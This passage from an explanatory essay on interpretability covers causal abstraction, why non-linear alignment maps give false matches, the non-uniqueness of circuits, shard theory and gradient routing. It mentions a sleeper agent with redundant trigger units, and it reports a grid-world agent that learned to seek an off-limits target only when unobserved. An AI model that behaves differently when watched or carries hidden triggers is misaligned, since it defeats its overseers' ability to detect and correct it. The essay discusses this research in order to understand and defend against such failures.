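| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

Two accounts of the last step fit this table. In the "first-only" account, the network outputs yes when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. In the "mismatch" account, it outputs yes whenever the two units differ. The accounts differ only when unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off, and no setting of the switches produces that combination.

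Using activation patching, a researcher can run the network with both switches off but replace unit 2's output with the 1 it gives when both are on. The result is 0 − 1 = −1, so the network answers no. The first-only account predicts this and the mismatch account doesn't. Researchers call this kind of patch an interchange intervention, and they score an account by how often it correctly predicts the network's answer after such a patch.

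In general, let τ be a map that translates states of the network N into states of the algorithm A, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. A is a causal abstraction of N if, for every permitted intervention I,

τ(N after I) = A after ω(I)

The strict version, constructive causal abstraction, gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that the groups can't overlap and that some units may belong to none of them. Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers usually relax this by adding an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Each variable then gets a group of coordinates instead of units, and after an intervention the researcher converts the coordinates back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, which gradient descent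 adjusts until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Nothing in the definition requires the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

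- Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as with strings of text, even if the list never ended.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the activations always determine the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match some of them to each variable.
- The network solves the task.

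These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

In the switch network, an unrestricted map can make a bad account look correct. The mismatch account failed because the network answers no when unit 1 is at 0 and unit 2 is at 1. An unrestricted map can leave the three natural states alone and assign different activations to the fourth, "only unit 2 is on", such as 1 for unit 1 and 0.2 for unit 2. Intervening to create that state now puts these activations into the network. The result is 0.8 and the answer is yes, so the mismatch account passes every test, although the network has not changed.

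No linear map could do this. Under the mismatch account, the output must be yes when the first variable comes from the "neither" run and the second from the "both" run, and also when the runs are swapped. With a linear map, the outputs of these two patched runs must have the same sum as the outputs of the two original runs, which is 0, so they can't both be above 0.5.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. In one task, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With their most complex map, an algorithm that computes both answers and compares them predicted the behaviour of a randomly initialised network more than 80% of the time.

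Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order in both sentences. The language models tested had from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model's accuracy did.

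However, the non-linear maps did badly on test sentences with names that were absent from their training data. An account that works only for familiar names fails the prediction requirement, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches. Testing on more inputs of the same kind may not expose them, because some of Sutter and colleagues' maps matched random networks even on examples held back from training.

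### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a behaviour has a unique explanation by the standards that interpretability researchers already use. They considered two strategies: finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for a matching part of the network. They trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits for the same behaviour, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests. These numbers grew dramatically with network size.

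Some of this variety is harmless. In the switch network, one researcher might treat unit 1's activity as a signal that at least one switch is on, and another might treat its inactivity as a signal that neither is on. Their diagrams would contain different logic gates but lead to the same predictions.

Redundancy can also lead to different divisions of the same network. Suppose two units in a sleeper agent each detect the trigger, and the model misbehaves if either is active. Each unit can reproduce the behaviour without the other, so a search could return two different circuits, both real. A developer who found and removed only one would still have a dangerous model. In this case, the network has a single correct description, which includes both units.

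*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, not only in toy networks. When it varied the inputs for a fixed task, the search returned circuits with different components that did the same job. The paper calls this phantom specialisation, because the model appears to have a separate circuit for each kind of input, although the search has only picked different members of a set of interchangeable circuits. A researcher could mistake these circuits for separate shards, since shards are supposed to be active in some contexts and not in others. To rule this out, the researcher should check whether each circuit works just as well in the other's context.

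*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found more serious differences. It varied seven defensible choices about how to carry out the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same behaviour in the same model and reach conclusions that differ in substance.

The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) started from a group of neurons that seemed to produce a language model's answer to a question, then tested every subset of that group. Smaller or different subsets that could also produce the answer were common when the model was unsure and rarer when it was confident. If this holds more widely, researchers looking for a subagent would do better to study decisions the model makes confidently.

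### Ways to choose between accounts

The most popular remedy is to require the alignment map to be linear, which excludes the mismatch account of the switch network. But it relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and some small networks don't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear "onion" representations. When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, so the restriction may do little harm for such models.

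*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject could be made to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were too limited to find meaningful representations in some harder tasks, but more flexible maps made false matches more likely.

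Another remedy is to prefer the simplest account that works. This would help with the sentence task, where the untrained model needed a complicated map, while a linear map gave a nearly perfect match for the trained one. But researchers would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same argument about how complex a probe should be was never settled. Simple components also don't guarantee a unique answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that learned feature directions, which researchers use to steer models, do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

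A researcher could instead require that the same parts appear whenever someone retrains the network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer, meaning that swapping their activations between runs had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. The set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The size of the set also depends on the 90% threshold, and further training could move a network across that threshold without changing its accuracy.

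These differences between training runs are a problem for general claims about what training produces, such as shard theory's account of how values form, but they don't show that any one network lacks definite parts. Two clocks may keep the same time with different numbers of gears, and each still has its own gears. So the claim that a particular model contains a subagent shouldn't require other training runs to produce the same parts.

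The remaining option is to accept several accounts as long as they predict the same effects of every intervention. Agency can similarly depend on a frame without being arbitrary. The interchangeable circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would probably qualify, but those in *Explanation Multiplicity* would not. Because accounts are usually only partly right, researchers would need to say how close two sets of predictions must be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that exact causal abstraction is poorly suited to judging closeness because an account either passes or fails, and suggests measuring distances between computations instead.

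This is probably the most useful standard for safety, because developers mainly need to know what a model will do and what would change it. But by this standard, if an account with two subagents and an account with three predict the same effects of every intervention, there is no answer to how many subagents the network contains.

### The argument that shards are not in the network

The forum post *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that looking for parts inside networks is mostly hopeless. It uses "shards" in its own sense, for pieces of the world such as farmers, bandits and kings. Gradient descent leaves imprints of these pieces on a network, but nothing concentrates an imprint in one spot in the weights or activations. The post compares studying a network's weights to studying a king's molecules. To understand a king, it would be better to look at the conflict between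 farmers and bandits that gave him a role.

A similar argument applies to shards in shard theory. The baby's reward history may explain its interest in juice well, even if those rewards produced the "one big circuit" that Millidge described instead of a separate shard.

One commenter agreed that an imprint needn't be concentrated in "one spot" if that meant a particular set of individual weights. But the weights might have another representation, one that follows the steps of the learned algorithm and ignores the boundaries between neurons, layers and attention heads. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such a representation.

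Another commenter thought the argument failed for activations. Kings matter only in some situations, the commenter argued, so it helps a network to tell those situations apart. Several later computations may need that distinction, and training should favour one shared feature over many incomplete copies. The post's author replied that the features found by sparse autoencoders correspond to features of text, not of reality. This reply may be a good reason to doubt that a language model understands kings, but it matters less for a shard in Pope and Turner's sense, which only has to steer behaviour.

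The reply about other representations is reasonable only within limits. An alignment map is also a new representation, and a flexible enough map can match a random network to an algorithm that the network doesn't run. A decomposition of the weights is evidence of real parts only if the method could have failed to find any. The conditions that Bushnaq and colleagues impose on their components are strict enough that their method could have failed.

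### Building the parts in

Developers could avoid some of these problems by deciding where the parts will be before training begins. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this. Turner, who co-founded shard theory, co-wrote the paper.

Training calculates gradients backwards from the loss, through each unit that contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a number α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

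∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

Here L is the loss, v is a unit, and the sum covers the later units u that use v's output. The tildes mark gradients the method has altered. In ordinary training, α = 1 everywhere. Setting α to 0 acts as a stop gradient, so no gradient from that example reaches the unit through that connection. A developer can choose the values of α to control which examples train which region.

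In a simple demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then rebuild them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well, but produced almost the same image for all the others. Without routing, a code learned from only one group of digits also works well for the other group, so ordinary training would not have produced this separation.

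In a language model with 303 million weights, "Gradient Routing" routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in 13 of the layers. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry without being routed to it. Increasing the entry's value during a run made the model write about California.

They also tried to confine knowledge of viruses to one region of a model with 700 million weights, by routing 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine". After training, they deleted the region, trained the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair the damage, and then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training it on two passages about hazardous biology. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion:

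| Test text | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the region initially hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so the region did not contain only knowledge of viruses. The model later recovered nearly all its ability on ordinary text but less of its ability on biology. The second row shows that the lasting damage went beyond the tokens the researchers had chosen.

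Another of their experiments comes close to building shards. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers want it to go only to the diamond. They can see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent can tell which squares they are watching. Under ordinary training, which penalised the agent only when the researchers saw it reach the ghost, it learned to avoid watched ghosts and to seek nearby unwatched ones.

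With gradient routing, the agent has a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that mixes their outputs. An observed episode trains only the module for the square the agent reached and the gate's choice of that module. All other episodes train the whole agent normally. The researchers then make the agent use only its diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, this worked about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much observation.

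The two modules fit Pope and Turner's definition of a shard unusually well. Each steers behaviour, the gate determines when each is active, and the researchers know which rewards were routed to each. They didn't know this for the cheese-seeking channels in the maze network. But the modules are separate because the researchers designed them that way, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces shards.

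### Why unlabelled examples end up in the right place

In most of these experiments, routing affected unlabelled data as well as labelled data. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption, in which routing some examples to a region creates features there that are also useful for related examples. When a related example is unlabelled, these features already help to predict it, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Consistent with this, absorption did not occur in a rival method that uses only one module per layer in each run, since the module that handles unlabelled examples then cannot use the other module's features.

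*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested absorption more directly with a modified method. The method calculates all the gradients normally, but when an example is labelled as unwanted, it discards the gradients for weights outside the chosen region. For some examples known to be harmless, it switches the region off so that the other weights learn to work without it. The remaining examples train all the weights.

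They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to confine the Spanish to one region. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. When they ran Spanish text through a trained model without masks, it mainly produced updates to the Spanish region, as absorption predicts.

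They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block. At the same performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, compared with 50 for a model whose biology was removed after training by a standard method. Their method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same performance on general text.

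Shilov and colleagues point out that their models were small, that they measured loss instead of dangerous abilities, and that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. They also hadn't tried mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to these models. It freezes the parameters that all tokens share and lets text about hazards update only designated hazard experts. The original experts train on general text while the hazard experts are switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. A developer can then remove the hazard experts.

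The developer has a list of the weights in a region built this way, so they can identify the region and test directly what it does by deleting it. They still have to choose the right examples, region and values of α, and Cloud and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to all three. Cloud and colleagues also warn that an agent won't always behave coherently after losing a module. The greater difficulty for subagents is that the method needs at least some labelled examples of whatever it confines. Text about viruses is easy to recognise, but to confine a deceptive subagent, a developer would first have to catch some of its deceptions.
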